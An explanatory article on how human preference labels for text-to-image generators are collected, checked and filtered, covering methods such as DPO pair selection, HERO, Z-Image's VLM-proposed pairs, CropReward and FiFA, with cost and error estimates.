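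Picking the best and worst images in a set gives a more reliable label than comparing two at random. If quality within a set follows a bell curve, the best and worst of six differ on average by about 2.2 times as much as two random images. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people who judge pairs correctly 73 percent of the time at a margin of 1 would do so 90 percent of the time at a margin of 2.2. However, the generator trains on fewer close pairs, and the labels don't record whether the best image was excellent and the worst dreadful or all six were nearly the same.

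Scores record how good each image is, but the LongCat rule discards most of that information. It never pairs a 5 with a 4 and never uses an image that scored 3. A set with scores of 5, 5, 4, 4, 4 and 3 therefore produces no pairs, although an annotator could easily have picked a best and a worst. Such sets become more common as the generator improves.

Comparing every pair preserves the most information about the images' order and can reveal annotators who contradict themselves. But it is by far the slowest option, and it doesn't show whether any of the images is good enough to imitate.

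*Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* partly tests whether reward models learn better from choices or from scores. Professional annotators compared about 182,000 pairs of videos and also scored each video from 1 to 5. Models trained on the choices were more accurate than those trained on the scores at every dataset size, probably because people could often still choose between two videos with the same score. But the models trained on scores learned to predict them directly, whereas Meituan first turned its scores into pairs, so the experiment doesn't show how much that conversion loses.

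### Repeated rounds and suspect pairs

*SAIL* (2026) explains that a fixed set of pairs resembles the generator's output less and less as training goes on. Meituan's LongCat team therefore experimented with several rounds of DPO. In multi-round DPO, the improved generator usually makes new images, annotators judge them and training resumes. The team doesn't report how many rounds it ran or whether people labelled new images each time.

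Later rounds also cost more per pair. If a generator improves from getting a prompt right a third of the time to 90 percent of the time, the share of sets with both a success and a failure falls from 91 to 47 percent. The team then has to generate and judge nearly twice as many sets to find the same number of useful ones.

The team also skipped pairs with unusually large gradients. Late in training, wrong labels tend to produce larger gradients than correct ones, so skipping these pairs removes likely labeling errors and takes no extra human time.

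This test is weak early in training because every pair has the same DPO weight, so differences in gradient size come mainly from the images. Later, a strict threshold could also remove correctly labeled pairs showing mistakes that the generator hasn't yet learned to avoid, which are the most useful pairs for training it. Meituan doesn't report the threshold or the share of pairs it skipped.

The published training settings give a rough upper limit on the number of pairs. DPO ran for 4,000 steps with batches of 64, so if these settings cover all rounds, the generator was trained on at most 256,000 different pairs. At four pairs per set of six, this would require 64,000 prompts and 384,000 scores. At 12 seconds per score, the fast end of the range for Zhao's experts, the scoring would take 1,280 hours and cost about $22,000 at $17 an hour. The real number of pairs may be much lower, because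 training often reuses pairs.

### What the human pairs contributed

The Qwen team reports that Qwen-Image's score on GenEval rose from 0.87 to 0.91 after preference training. GenEval automatically tests whether images contain the right objects, colours, numbers and positions. Object placement improved most, from 0.76 to 0.87. Giving each object the right colour or other attribute improved from 0.77 to 0.83, and counting improved from 0.89 to 0.93.

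It is unclear how much of this gain came from the human pairs. The lower score is from the model after ordinary fine-tuning, and the higher one is from after both DPO and GRPO. The team used DPO for most of the preference training and a smaller amount of GRPO for refinement, but even a little GRPO could raise the score a lot if its reward model checks objects, as the test does. The team doesn't name the reward model or give a score for DPO alone.

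Alibaba could have used human evaluators to measure the difference preference training made. On AI Arena, its comparison site, more than 200 evaluators had compared Qwen-Image with five commercial generators, and each model had been in at least 10,000 comparisons. Qwen-Image ranked third, but the ranking doesn't include the version from before preference training.

Meituan credits DPO with significantly reducing the share of bad images and making the generator more reliable. It gives no figures, and its benchmark tables show only the finished model, which also had further reinforcement learning. It makes the same claim about the editing model, for which DPO was the last stage of training. Testing that model just before and after DPO would have isolated the effect of the human pairs. The team says its comparisons showed that skipping suspect pairs and limiting the distance from the reference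 model were crucial, but it doesn't publish those results either.

The Qwen-Image and LongCat-Image reports are therefore better evidence of what large developers choose to pay for than of how much each label improves the generator. HERO is a much smaller project, but it counts every human judgment and measures how much the generator improved.

### HERO: one person in the training loop

Hiranaka and colleagues, mostly at Sony AI and National Taiwan University, wanted to teach Stable Diffusion 1.5 to handle a single difficult prompt with as few human judgments as possible. Each round of training has four steps:

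1. The generator makes 64 images, or 128 for the prompt "1 hand".
2. One person marks each image as good or bad and then picks the best of the good ones.
3. A small network learns to turn each image into a list of 4,096 numbers, so that good images are more similar to the best one than bad images are. An image's similarity to the best one becomes its reward.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the generator more likely to repeat the denoising steps that led to high rewards.

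The third step turns simple marks into graded rewards based on each image's similarity to the best one. Two images marked good might have similarities of 0.9 and 0.6, so the first has more influence on the generator. In a test with a prompt for narcissus flowers beside a spring, training with a reward of 1 for good and 0 for bad reached a 78 percent success rate. Rewarding similarity to the average of the good images reached 82 percent, and rewarding similarity to the best one reached 91 percent. With 200 images per version, the 9-point gap between the last two has a margin of error of about 7 points.

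After the first round, the generator starts half of the new images near the noise that produced the best image, and the other half near the noise behind all the good ones. This makes use of the seed's strong influence on an image's content. In the tests, starting from completely random noise instead slowed the improvement.

Three people each trained the generator on four prompts, giving 512 judgments per prompt. The table compares the success rates, in percent, with those of other methods. DreamBooth fine-tunes a generator on a handful of images, here the four that the evaluator liked best. The PickScore column shows the results of reinforcement learning with PickScore as the reward.

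| Prompt | Original | Prompt rewritten by GPT-4 | DreamBooth | PickScore | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One blue rose in a vase | 35.4 | 47.9 | 47.9 | 71.0 | 80.7 |
| Black cat in a cardboard box | 42.2 | 36.5 | 45.3 | 55.5 | 75.0 |
| Narcissus and its reflection | 40.6 | 27.6 | 85.4 | 61.5 | 91.2 |
| Mountains from a train window | 41.2 | 93.8 | 92.2 | 37.5 | 99.5 |

HERO did best on all four prompts, but sometimes a method that needed much less human input came close. Rewriting the prompt got the train window right 93.8 percent of the time, with no human judgments. DreamBooth reached 85.4 percent on the narcissus prompt with four chosen images. The black cat and blue rose prompts are stronger evidence for live feedback, although results on them also varied most between evaluators, with standard deviations of 13.0 and 11.5 points.

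With PickScore, the train-window images came out worse than the original generator's. Hiranaka and colleagues suggest that people usually prefer a landscape without a window frame in the way, which conflicts with this request. A few hundred judgments made specifically for this task were more useful than the over half a million votes behind PickScore.

The team compared HERO's results on hands with those of D3PO, an earlier method that also collects human judgments during training. According to *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025), D3PO learns directly from human comparisons without a reward model. D3PO produced normal hands 33.3 percent of the time after about 5,000 judgments, while HERO went from 11.9 to 34.2 percent after 1,152. D3PO's figure comes from its own paper, so different people judged the two sets of hands.

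### What live feedback costs

Evaluators took about half a second to mark an image as good or bad, and up to 10 seconds to find the best of 128. The hand experiment therefore took about 11 minutes of judging in total, which would cost roughly $3 at $17 an hour. Judging was fast partly because the prompt and the criteria never changed. An annotator working through thousands of different prompts has to read each one before looking at the images.

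The evaluator also has to wait while the generator is updated. Each update took about 150 seconds, or 22 minutes over nine rounds, twice as long as the judging. The team had already cut the training time to a quarter by using only the last few denoising steps. Developers who label images in large batches avoid this wait, because annotators can work on other prompts while the generator trains.

### One person's taste

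In the train-window experiment, one evaluator preferred green mountains and another preferred snowy ones. Each evaluator's generator still produced the preferred scenery when given a new prompt about a hiker on a hill. This is useful in a personal image generator, but in a public one, even though no prompt had mentioned snow, one annotator's taste in scenery would affect everyone's pictures.

Training for a more general goal can also improve results on other prompts. After the model was trained on a single suggestive prompt to reduce nudity, its share of safe images on 14 other risky prompts rose from 57.5 to 87.0 percent.

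The success rates in the table probably overstate how much the generator itself learned. Hiranaka and colleagues measured them on images from the final round, which started from noise close to that of earlier successes. The success rate would probably be lower with ordinary random noise. The people who judged the final images had also trained the generator, so they were checking whether it met their own standards. The trained generator's images were also slightly less varied than the original generator's.

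HERO can only make successes more common, so the generator has to produce at least one in the first round. If it gets a prompt right 1 percent of the time, a batch of 64 images has only a 47 percent chance of containing a success.

The method also handles one prompt at a time, and the small network that computes the rewards learns only about images for that prompt. At 512 judgments per prompt, 10,000 prompts would take 5.1 million judgments, about as many votes as Arena used for its reward model.

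## A model proposes pairs and people check them: Z-Image

The annotators for Qwen-Image, LongCat-Image and HERO looked at every candidate image, although many sets contain no usable pair. A VLM can search the images first and propose likely pairs, so people only have to check those. *Z-Image* (2025) gives the clearest published account of this method, which a team at Alibaba used to train an open generator with 6 billion parameters.

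### Why spelling and counting, but not beauty

The team used the method only for questions with a right answer, such as whether a sign has the requested spelling or a picture has the requested number of objects. A current VLM can often answer these, and a person can quickly confirm the answer. People can also choose pairs for beauty or style, but the team notes that finding enough informative ones is slow and takes a lot of expert work. It therefore left aesthetics and realism to a reward model and online training with GRPO, after DPO.

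Results in *Imag-Eval* (2026), a framework for testing image generators, support this choice. The framework uses object-detection software to check counts, sizes and positions automatically. But when a VLM judged an image's "cohesiveness", it rarely agreed with people more than 70 percent of the time, and rewording the instructions didn't help enough.

The reward model for Z-Image still learned from human ratings. To measure how well an image follows its prompt, the team split the prompt into elements such as objects, attributes and positions, and raters clicked on the ones that were wrong in the image. If a prompt has eight elements and the rater clicks on two, the image scores 0.75.

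Even a question with a right answer needs a clear standard. If two coins in an image have merged, two people may count them differently. Text should be judged against the spelling in the prompt, even if it is nonstandard, because the owner of a shop called KWIK MART wants that spelling on the sign. When *Imag-Eval* tested generators on prompts with deliberate typos, 30 percent of the failures it examined contained a different spelling error from the one requested.

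### One shop sign, from samples to a checked pair

Take the prompt "a bakery at dawn with a sign that reads FRESH BREAD DAILY". The Z-Image team doesn't publish an example or the number of images per prompt, so this one is invented. Suppose a generator makes four images:

| Image | Text on the sign | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| A | FRESH BREAD DAILY | Yes |
| B | FRESH BRAED DAILY | No |
| C | FRESH BREAD DALY | No |
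| D | FRESH, followed by scribbles | No |

The pair then takes shape in three steps:

1. The VLM reads each sign and compares it with the requested text. It marks A as correct and the others as wrong.
2. The software proposes pairs with A as the preferred image and B, C or D as the rejected one.
3. A person looks at a proposed pair, say A and B, and confirms that A has the right text and B doesn't. The pair can now enter DPO training. If the proposal is wrong, the person removes or corrects it.

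The team calls the last step verification and cleaning, but doesn't describe what the checkers saw or what instructions they had.

The label depends only on the text. Other differences should even out over many pairs, as with the warm light in the coin example, unless correct spelling tends to come with a certain look. Large, plain letters are probably easier to draw correctly than small, ornate ones, so the generator may also learn to make the letters on its signs larger and plainer.

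### What checking saves

Checking a pair may not be much faster than labelling one, since the person has to read both signs either way, so more of the time saved probably comes from seeing fewer useless pairs. If one image in three has the correct text, only 44 percent of random pairs contain one correct and one incorrect sign, and a person has to look at 2.3 pairs on average to find a usable one. If one image in twenty is correct, the average rises to 10.5.

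Now suppose a VLM accepts 95 percent of correct signs and wrongly accepts 5 percent of incorrect ones. The table shows how many pairs a person has to view for each usable pair, with the cost at the earlier estimate of $0.12 per view:

| Share of images with correct text | Random pairs | Proposed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| One in three | 2.3 ($0.27) | 1.1 ($0.14) |
| One in twenty | 10.5 ($1.26) | 2.0 ($0.24) |

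The VLM saves the most work on hard prompts, but its proposals are least reliable there. When only one image in twenty shows a correct sign, the VLM rejects most of the incorrect signs but still accepts as many of them as correct ones, so half of its proposals are wrong. The human check therefore matters much more on these prompts than on easy ones.

The Z-Image team claims that its method dramatically increased throughput and consistency compared with purely manual work, but gives no figures for either. It also doesn't report how many pairs it made, how many people checked them or how many proposals they rejected. The published training cost of about $628,000 covers only GPU rental.

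A VLM is plausibly more consistent than human annotators, because it applies much the same standard to every image, while people's standards differ. But it can also be consistently wrong, for example if it always misreads a certain typeface.

### Wrong proposals and missed pairs

Suppose the VLM misreads the sign in image B, BRAED, as BREAD, because BREAD is the more likely word, and proposes B as the preferred image over C. Both signs are misspelled, so the pair is wrong. A careful checker will notice this, but a hurried one may make the same mistake and pass the pair. The generator then learns from a preferred image with a spelling error.

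The VLM can also fail to propose a good pair. If A has ornate lettering that the VLM can't read, it marks all four images as wrong and proposes nothing. It also proposes nothing if three signs are correct and it misreads the fourth, BRAED, as correct. The checkers never see these images, so even perfect checking can't recover the pair.

Missed pairs do more harm than the smaller dataset alone would, because the VLM misses some kinds of pairs more often than others. If it performs poorly on handwriting, the training set will contain few handwritten signs, and the generator will improve least at drawing them.

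Both kinds of error are realistic. *ReViCo* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested VLMs on 1,229 real photographs, some of which contained misspelled text. GPT-5.4 missed 30 percent of the photographs with an error. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed fewer than 3 percent, but a fifth of the photographs it flagged had no error. The task was harder than checking a generated sign, because the VLMs had to work out from the scene what the text should be. The prompt for a generated sign contains the exact words. But *ReViCo* found that most of the models also had trouble reading the text itself, and knowing the right words doesn't fix that.

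A team can estimate how many pairs its VLM misses by having people check a random sample of the image sets from which it proposed nothing. Suppose there are 10,000 such sets and people find a good pair in 40 of the 500 they check. That is 8 percent, with a margin of error of 2.4 points, so the VLM has missed roughly 560 to 1,040 pairs. A team could also plant known errors to find out which typefaces a VLM can't read, or which checkers aren't paying attention. Zhang and colleagues used an image editor to put misspellings into 4,531 photographs as training data for VLMs, and the same technique would work here. The Z-Image team doesn't report any such test.

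### From single words to complicated layouts

The Z-Image team started DPO with simple prompts that asked for one word or a few objects, then moved on to prompts with several elements, complex layouts or difficult styles.

This order makes sense because a hard prompt yields few pairs until the generator has improved. Suppose the generator draws each letter correctly 95 percent of the time. It will get all 15 letters of FRESH BREAD DAILY right 46 percent of the time, and 87 percent of sets of four images will be usable, meaning they contain both a correct and an incorrect sign. A menu board with 60 letters will be correct only 5 percent of the time, and 17 percent of sets will be usable. If training on short texts raises accuracy to 99 percent per letter, the menu board will be correct 55 percent of the time and 87 percent of sets will be usable. This benefit depends on making new images as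 training proceeds, and the team doesn't say whether it did.

The team also chose pairs by how much the two images differed. It began with pairs whose images differed moderately, then gradually added pairs with larger or subtler differences. The team reports, again without figures, that this sped up training and improved the final generator, but it doesn't explain how it measured the difference between images.

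The DPO loss may explain why very similar pairs are a poor start. Suppose the misspelled word covers 1 percent of the image and the average denoising error is 0.1, as in the earlier coin example. If the network gets 10 percent worse at denoising only that word, the average error rises by 0.0001. With an effective β of 2,000, that adds 0.2 to the margin, whereas a 1 percent increase in error across the whole image would add 2. Other changes can therefore easily outweigh small differences in lettering.

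When the two images in a pair are very different, training can reward any of the differences along with the right text, as with Qwen-Image's reference images. Two similar street scenes, one with a clearly garbled sign, avoid both problems. Once the generator can tell readable text from scribbles, it can learn more from pairs that differ by a single letter.

### How well the finished generator spells and counts

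Z-Image is very good at spelling the text in its images. On CVTG-2K, a test with two to five separate pieces of text per image, it got 86.7 percent of words right, compared with 85.7 percent for OpenAI's GPT Image 1 and 82.9 percent for Qwen-Image. It is weaker at counting, with a GenEval counting score of 0.78, compared with 0.89 for Qwen-Image before preference training.

The checked pairs may have contributed little to the good spelling. The team says that accurate lettering depended heavily on training captions that transcribe the text in each image, and that the generator learned most of its Chinese lettering early in training, long before DPO.

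The team doesn't test the generator just before and after DPO. It shows the overall effect of its preference training only through example images from versions of Z-Image-Turbo, a faster model that runs the network 8 times per image instead of about 100. Turbo got 85.9 percent of words right on CVTG-2K and scored 0.77 for counting, both slightly below the slower model. If only Turbo had the preference training, as the order of the stages suggests, these scores show no clear benefit from it. But the speed-up probably reduced quality somewhat, which could hide a gain from the pairs.

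### Do checkers accept whatever they see?

People who see a proposed answer may accept it without looking closely. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this with 2,784 people, who checked greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. The researchers wrote the figures themselves, made some of them wrong, and presented them as an AI's answers.

Participants caught 82 percent of the errors that resembled typos, such as a changed digit, and about 77 percent of figures taken from the wrong cell of the table. They caught only 31 percent of the errors that required understanding the rules of the task to spot. Checking the letters on a sign is most like spotting a changed digit, while deciding whether a half-hidden coin counts is more like applying a rule.

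These rates can be used to roughly estimate how much a human check reduces errors. In the example with one correct image in three, about 12 of 100 proposed pairs are wrong. If checkers catch 82 percent of those and keep all the good pairs, 2.4 percent of the remaining pairs are wrong. If they catch only 31 percent, 8.6 percent are wrong.

Beck and colleagues also asked half of the participants to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one. This extra work made them miss more errors but also reject fewer correct answers, and overall accuracy didn't fall. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no clear difference. People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptics did.

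Hiding the VLM's verdict may keep people from relying on it too much. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared different kinds of AI help with fact-checking. Participants relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence, but not when they saw only the search results and quotations it had found. However, even this second kind of help stopped improving their accuracy as they gained practice. For a shop sign, the equivalent would be an enlarged view of the lettering next to the requested text, without showing which image the VLM prefers.

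Suggestions are a bigger problem for matters of taste. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 people chose themes for quotations from community discussions, where several answers can be reasonable. Those who saw a language model's suggestions adopted many of them, which significantly changed the mix of labels. They felt more confident but didn't work faster. On the main dataset, they averaged 66 to 91 seconds per quotation, compared with 54 seconds without suggestions, though part of the difference came from an extra question about the suggestions. If people checked a VLM's aesthetic judgments in the same way, the labels would appear to be human judgments but partly reflect the VLM's, and they might not cost any less. This is a stronger reason not to use the method for aesthetics than the expense that the Z-Image team mentions.

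Good instructions and tools can make human checking much more effective. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), people checked preference pairs of text responses. The resulting reward model's score rose by 0.4 points when the checkers saw only the conversation and the two responses, by 1.1 with added guidance for each pair, and by 3.2 with a full set of rules and tools such as search engines. Each method used a different set of pairs, and this alone could account for up to 0.6 points, so the smallest gain may be due to chance. In a separate test, filtering by language models alone added only 0.1 points.

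### CropReward: models decide how many people vote

In Z-Image's pipeline, the VLM decides which pairs people see. *CropReward* (Sheng, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses VLMs only to decide how many people should judge each pair. The project is about cropping photographs rather than generating images, and people judge which crop looks better, which is a matter of taste.

Each of 1,019 photographs had 14 crops from different models. With the original, each photograph had 15 candidates and therefore 105 pairs, or 106,995 pairs in total. Five VLMs, none of which had made any of the crops, chose the better image in each pair or marked the two as equal. Twenty graduate students specializing in image aesthetics then assigned all the final labels without seeing the VLMs' votes.

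Sheng and colleagues don't report how often the VLMs agreed, so the saving depends on an assumption. The table uses an invented mix for 100 pairs:

| VLM votes | People per pair | Assumed number of pairs | Human votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 2 | 50 | 100 |
| 4–1 or 3–1–1 | 4 | 30 | 120 |
| 3–2 or 2–2–1 | 6 | 20 | 120 |
| Total | | 100 | 340 |

Six votes on each of the 100 pairs would make 600, so this mix saves 43 percent. Over the whole dataset, that is about 278,000 votes, or $33,000 at $0.12 each. If only 20 pairs in 100 were unanimous and the other two groups had 40 each, the saving would fall to 27 percent.

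The real saving is somewhat smaller, because another person votes whenever the assigned people disagree. If that happens on 40 percent of pairs in the first mix, the total rises to 380 votes and the saving falls to 37 percent. Some of these extra votes can't change the majority, such as a fifth vote after a 3–1 split.

But the rule is efficient for the unanimous pairs. If there are only two possible answers, two people and a tiebreaker always give the same result as a majority of three. If each person is right 80 percent of the time and errors are independent, the label is right 89.6 percent of the time and takes an average of 2.3 votes instead of 3.

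Because people give every label, they can overrule a mistake that all five VLMs share. If the VLMs all prefer a crop that cuts off someone's feet, the two people can still choose the other image. But a pair the VLMs agree on gets few votes, even if people would find it difficult. The method saves votes on the right pairs only if pairs that divide VLMs also tend to divide people, and Sheng and colleagues don't publish figures on this.

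The labels were good enough to train a useful reward model, which matched the human label on 76 to 78 percent of test pairs, compared with 56 to 59 percent for HPSv3. The team then used it to train a cropping model, which human judges preferred in 75.7 percent of 3,000 comparisons with six other methods. But the team didn't train a second reward model on six votes per pair, so it is unclear whether the extra votes would have improved the result.

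### Leaving people only the disagreements

A cheaper method is to accept a label automatically when several models agree and ask people only about the rest. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Corrected Labels Learning*, tried this on image classification, where the task is to name what an image shows. They used two models, CLIP and Qwen2.5-VL, on six datasets:

| Dataset | Images on which the models agreed | Agreed labels that were right | All labels after correction |
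|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 64.4 percent | 98.5 percent | 99.1 percent |
| Food-101 (dishes) | 49.3 percent | 96.5 percent | 98.3 percent |
| Tiny-ImageNet (objects and animals) | 35.9 percent | 94.6 percent | 98.1 percent |
| CIFAR-100 (objects and animals) | 44.0 percent | 93.0 percent | 96.9 percent |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 26.4 percent | 81.8 percent | 95.2 percent |
| DTD (textures) | 48.0 percent | 81.3 percent | 91.0 percent |

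On Caltech-101, people would label only about a third of the images. On satellite images and textures, nearly a fifth of the agreed labels were wrong, and nobody would check them. The figures in the last column are also optimistic because they would require perfect human correction.

Adding a third model can make the results worse if two matching answers are enough to accept a label. On Caltech-101, this sent fewer images to people, and the accuracy of the classifier trained on the labels fell from 94.7 to 74.2 percent.

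Agreement between two models is weaker evidence that a label is correct for preference pairs than for classification. Two models that make independent mistakes will rarely pick the same wrong category out of 100, but when they choose between two images, they agree whenever both are wrong. If each model is right 80 percent of the time and their errors are independent, 5.9 percent of the labels they agree on are wrong. If each is still right 80 percent of the time but both mislabel the same 10 percent of pairs, and their other errors are independent, the figure rises to 13.5 percent.

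Sending people the pairs that a single model is unsure about can still work if people judge those pairs better than the model does. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, the AI was right 87.7 percent of the time, and the majority answer of human raters was right 80.6 percent of the time. But on the 280 of 1,918 statements where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3 percent of the time and the AI 60.5 percent. Giving people only those statements raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent, or 91.3 percent when they also saw the evidence the AI had found. The researchers chose the confidence cutoff using the same statements, so the gain may be slightly smaller on new ones.

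None of this catches a mistake that a model makes with high confidence, or one that two models share. To catch those, people also need to label a random sample of the pairs that the models would otherwise label on their own. A method such as DeDPO can then use those human labels to correct for the models' bias.

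## Discarding pairs after people have labelled them: FiFA

Z-Image and CropReward use models to save human time before or during voting. A team can also filter pairs after voting, by collecting as many human-labelled pairs as it can and then using software to select a small part of them for training. This doesn't recover the money spent on votes, but it saves computing time and may give a better generator. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Filtering of Human Feedback Data for Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, used a method they call FiFA to cut the second version of Pick-a-Pic from about 850,000 pairs to 5,000, or 0.6 percent.

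### How FiFA scores a pair

FiFA gives every pair an importance score with three parts:

importance = margin + α × prompt quality + γ × log(distance)

The team set both weights, α and γ, to 0.5.

The margin is the absolute difference between the scores that a reward model gives the two images. For Pick-a-Pic, the team used PickScore.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, a language model, scores the quality of each prompt from 0 to 10. Clear prompts of moderate difficulty score higher, typos and repetition lower the score, and sexual or violent prompts get a 0. A prompt for a halfling riding a "friendly fuzzy spider" scored 9, while "text that says smile" scored 4 and "BATMAN" scored 3.

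Distance measures how unusual a prompt is. A text encoder turns each prompt into a list of numbers, and the software measures how far that list is from the lists for similar prompts. Without this measure, near-copies of a few prompts could fill the training set.

Ideally, FiFA would choose the 5,000 pairs with the best combination of total margin, total prompt quality and prompt variety. That is impractical because the variety a prompt adds depends on which others are chosen. FiFA instead measures each prompt's distance from others in the whole dataset, which gives every pair a fixed score. It then sorts the pairs by score and keeps the top 5,000, normally with no more than five per prompt. The drawback is that if thousands of users asked for portraits, every portrait prompt loses points, even when no portraits have been selected yet.

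The numbers in this example are invented:

| Pair | Margin | Prompt quality | log(distance) | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cat knight against a knight with no cat | 3.0 | 8 | −0.2 | 6.9 |
| Four coins against five | 0.4 | 8 | −0.2 | 4.3 |
| A clear winner for an unsafe prompt | 3.0 | 0 | −0.2 | 2.9 |

An unsafe prompt loses points, but a big enough margin can still get it in.

None of the three parts depends on which image the user picked. A team with a reward model could therefore run the same screen before the vote and pay only for the 5,000 pairs it will use. At $0.12 per vote, the labels would cost $600 instead of $102,000. Yang and colleagues had no reason to try this, since their votes were free, and PickScore had itself been trained on over half a million votes from the same app.

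The user's vote also adds little information on such pairs. A PickScore margin of 3 means, under the Bradley-Terry formula, a predicted 95 percent chance that the user prefers the higher-scoring image. In the other 5 percent of cases, FiFA keeps the pair with the user's label, and that label may well be a mistake.

### What 5,000 pairs achieved

Yang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL with Diffusion-DPO. For SDXL, training on the selected pairs took 18.3 hours on one A6000 GPU, including the time to score the data. Training on the full set would take an estimated 1,760 hours, based on the speed of the first 20 steps, so FiFA needed about 1 percent of the computing time. The reduction was smaller for Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 56.2 hours to 13.6.

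The team then asked 24 people to compare images from the two versions of SDXL on 400 prompts, with three people judging each prompt. They preferred the FiFA version 54.8 percent of the time and the full-data version 37.0 percent, and the rest were ties. The 17.8-point lead has a margin of error of about 9 points, even if the three judgments on each prompt are counted as one. The team paid each participant $15, for a total of $360.

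Filtering also made the generator safer. The team generated 200 images for each of three prompts, such as "a woman standing", and three of the researchers marked the harmful ones, including nudity. Training on all of Pick-a-Pic raised the share of harmful images by at least 30 percent on every prompt. Training on only the pairs FiFA kept produced a generator that made fewer harmful images than the original.

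It is less clear how much of this came from choosing the right pairs. The short SDXL run took 100 steps with 128 pairs each, so it used each selected pair two or three times. The team could have shortened the run without filtering the pairs. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the team also used much smaller batches and ten times the learning rate when training on the selected pairs rather than the full set.

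A fairer comparison is with 5,000 pairs chosen at random. FiFA also beat this baseline as measured by PickScore, but no human raters compared the two.

### Why fewer pairs can work better

Most of Pick-a-Pic's pairs have small margins, and near-ties carry little information. At a margin of 0.2, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that 55 percent of users pick the higher-scoring image. Of 100 votes, 45 cancel 45 others, leaving 10 to push the generator in a consistent direction. At a margin of 3, the split is 95 to 5, which leaves 90. A clear pair therefore contributes about as much as nine near-ties at the start of training.

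This alone would only make training faster. The full set is 170 times as large as the selection, so it still contains more information in total. But a wrong label pushes the model in the wrong direction, and the push gets stronger as training goes on. On near-ties with a 55–45 split, the wrong labels stop all progress once the generator's margin reaches 0.2. When 95 percent of labels are right, this doesn't happen until the margin reaches about 3. Li, Yang and colleagues trace this sensitivity to the loss itself in *α-DPO*. They show that existing DPO losses amount to minimizing a measure of distance between distributions that makes the model account for all the data, including the mistakes.

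Yang and colleagues add an argument from the theory of experimental design. If an image's reward is a weighted sum of its features, such as sharpness and the number of coins, then estimating the weights takes the fewest samples when the compared images have large and varied differences. In the same way, two points far apart fix the slope of a line better than two close together. The assumption fails if the reward depends on combinations of features.

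The team also found that filtering out too many pairs hurts performance. Stable Diffusion 1.5 improved as the number of selected pairs rose to 5,000, then got worse as more were added. The generator overfitted to a few prompts when the selection was smaller, while larger selections let in weaker pairs.

### What a margin filter throws away

Selecting pairs with large margins favours obvious differences, such as a cat missing from one image. These pairs help a weak generator a lot, but a strong one rarely omits the cat. Improving it further requires pairs with subtler differences, such as BREAD spelled correctly in one image and as BRAED in the other. A reward model that judges overall appeal may score those two images almost equally, and FiFA would then discard the kind of pair that the Z-Image team paid people to check.

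Big differences between the images in a pair can also hide the reason for a preference, as with Qwen-Image's reference images. *Di3PO* (2026) addresses this by training on pairs that differ as little as possible except in the one quality that needs improving.

FiFA's approach is supported by a test in which Yang and colleagues removed the 10% of pairs with the largest margins before making their selection, and the results got much worse. Stable Diffusion 1.5 evidently still made obvious mistakes in 2024. The test would be worth repeating on a newer generator and with a judge other than PickScore.

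Selecting pairs with a reward model also introduces that model's biases into the data. If PickScore gives more weight to vivid colour than people do, pairs in which the more vivid image won will have inflated margins and be more likely to be selected. The selected set will then overstate how much people like vivid images, even if every label in it is an honest human vote.

### Circular evaluation

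An evaluation of the trained generator is circular when it uses the same score that selected or labelled the training pairs. Some improvement in that score is then expected even if the images are no better. For example, if PickScore selects pairs with vivid winners, the generator learns to make vivid images, and PickScore rates them highly whether or not people like them.

Yang and colleagues saw this effect when they ran FiFA on Pick-a-Pic, with PickScore as the selector, and on HPD v2, with HPSv2 as the selector. The table gives SDXL's scores on the Pick-a-Pic test prompts. The scores before training differ slightly because the team measured them separately for each dataset.

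| Training data | PickScore | HPSv2 | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.23 | 26.85 | 5.83 |
| All of Pick-a-Pic | 22.73 | 27.32 | 5.82 |
| 5,000 pairs selected with PickScore | 22.76 | 27.42 | 5.89 |
| None | 22.28 | 26.85 | 5.83 |
| All of HPD v2 | 22.32 | 26.98 | 5.84 |
| 5,000 pairs selected with HPSv2 | 22.24 | 27.26 | 5.93 |

When HPSv2 was used to select the pairs, the HPSv2 score rose three times as much as it did with the full dataset, but PickScore fell slightly below its value before training. The same happened on two other sets of prompts. Whether filtering appears to help therefore depends on which score is used to judge it. The Pick-a-Pic version did better, since selecting pairs with PickScore also raised the HPSv2 score.

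The human comparison and the count of harmful images avoid this problem because people judged the results. The aesthetic score largely avoids it too, since it played no part in the selection, but it ignores the prompt. The experiments on why FiFA works are mostly circular, because the team used PickScore to judge the results when it found that large margins matter most and that 5,000 pairs is the best number.

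### When the better image is also worse

A filter based on a single margin treats a pair as either clear or doubtful, but in many pairs one image is clearly better on one criterion and the other is clearly better on another. Suppose one image shows the requested four coins in flat, grey light, and the other shows five coins in a beautiful sunset. If a user who cares about the count picks the first, training teaches the generator to draw both the correct number of coins and grey light. When another user picks a beautiful image with the wrong count, training pushes the generator the opposite way on both count and lighting.

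Two papers presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026 address such conflicts. In *Learning from Noisy Preferences*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) keep the images but discard most of the votes. They scored every pair in Pick-a-Pic's second version with PickScore, HPSv2, ImageReward, CLIP and the aesthetic score. A pair counted as clean only if all five scores favoured the image the user chose. Of the 851,293 pairs, 176,999 (21 percent) met this standard.

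This doesn't prove that the other 79 percent contain a real conflict. If five models each matched the user's choice 73 percent of the time, with independent errors, all five would match it on 21 percent of pairs anyway. Three of the five are also meant to predict overall preference, so a disagreement between them is more likely to be an error than a sign of competing criteria.

The team first trained the generator with DPO on the clean pairs, then used it to relabel the remaining 674,294 pairs. At each noise level, the generator's DPO margin indicates which image wins and how strongly. The software accepts the new label if the margin is large enough for that level, so one pair can have different winners at different levels. Rough structure forms at high noise and detail at low noise, so the first coin image could win at high noise for its count and the second at low noise for its light.

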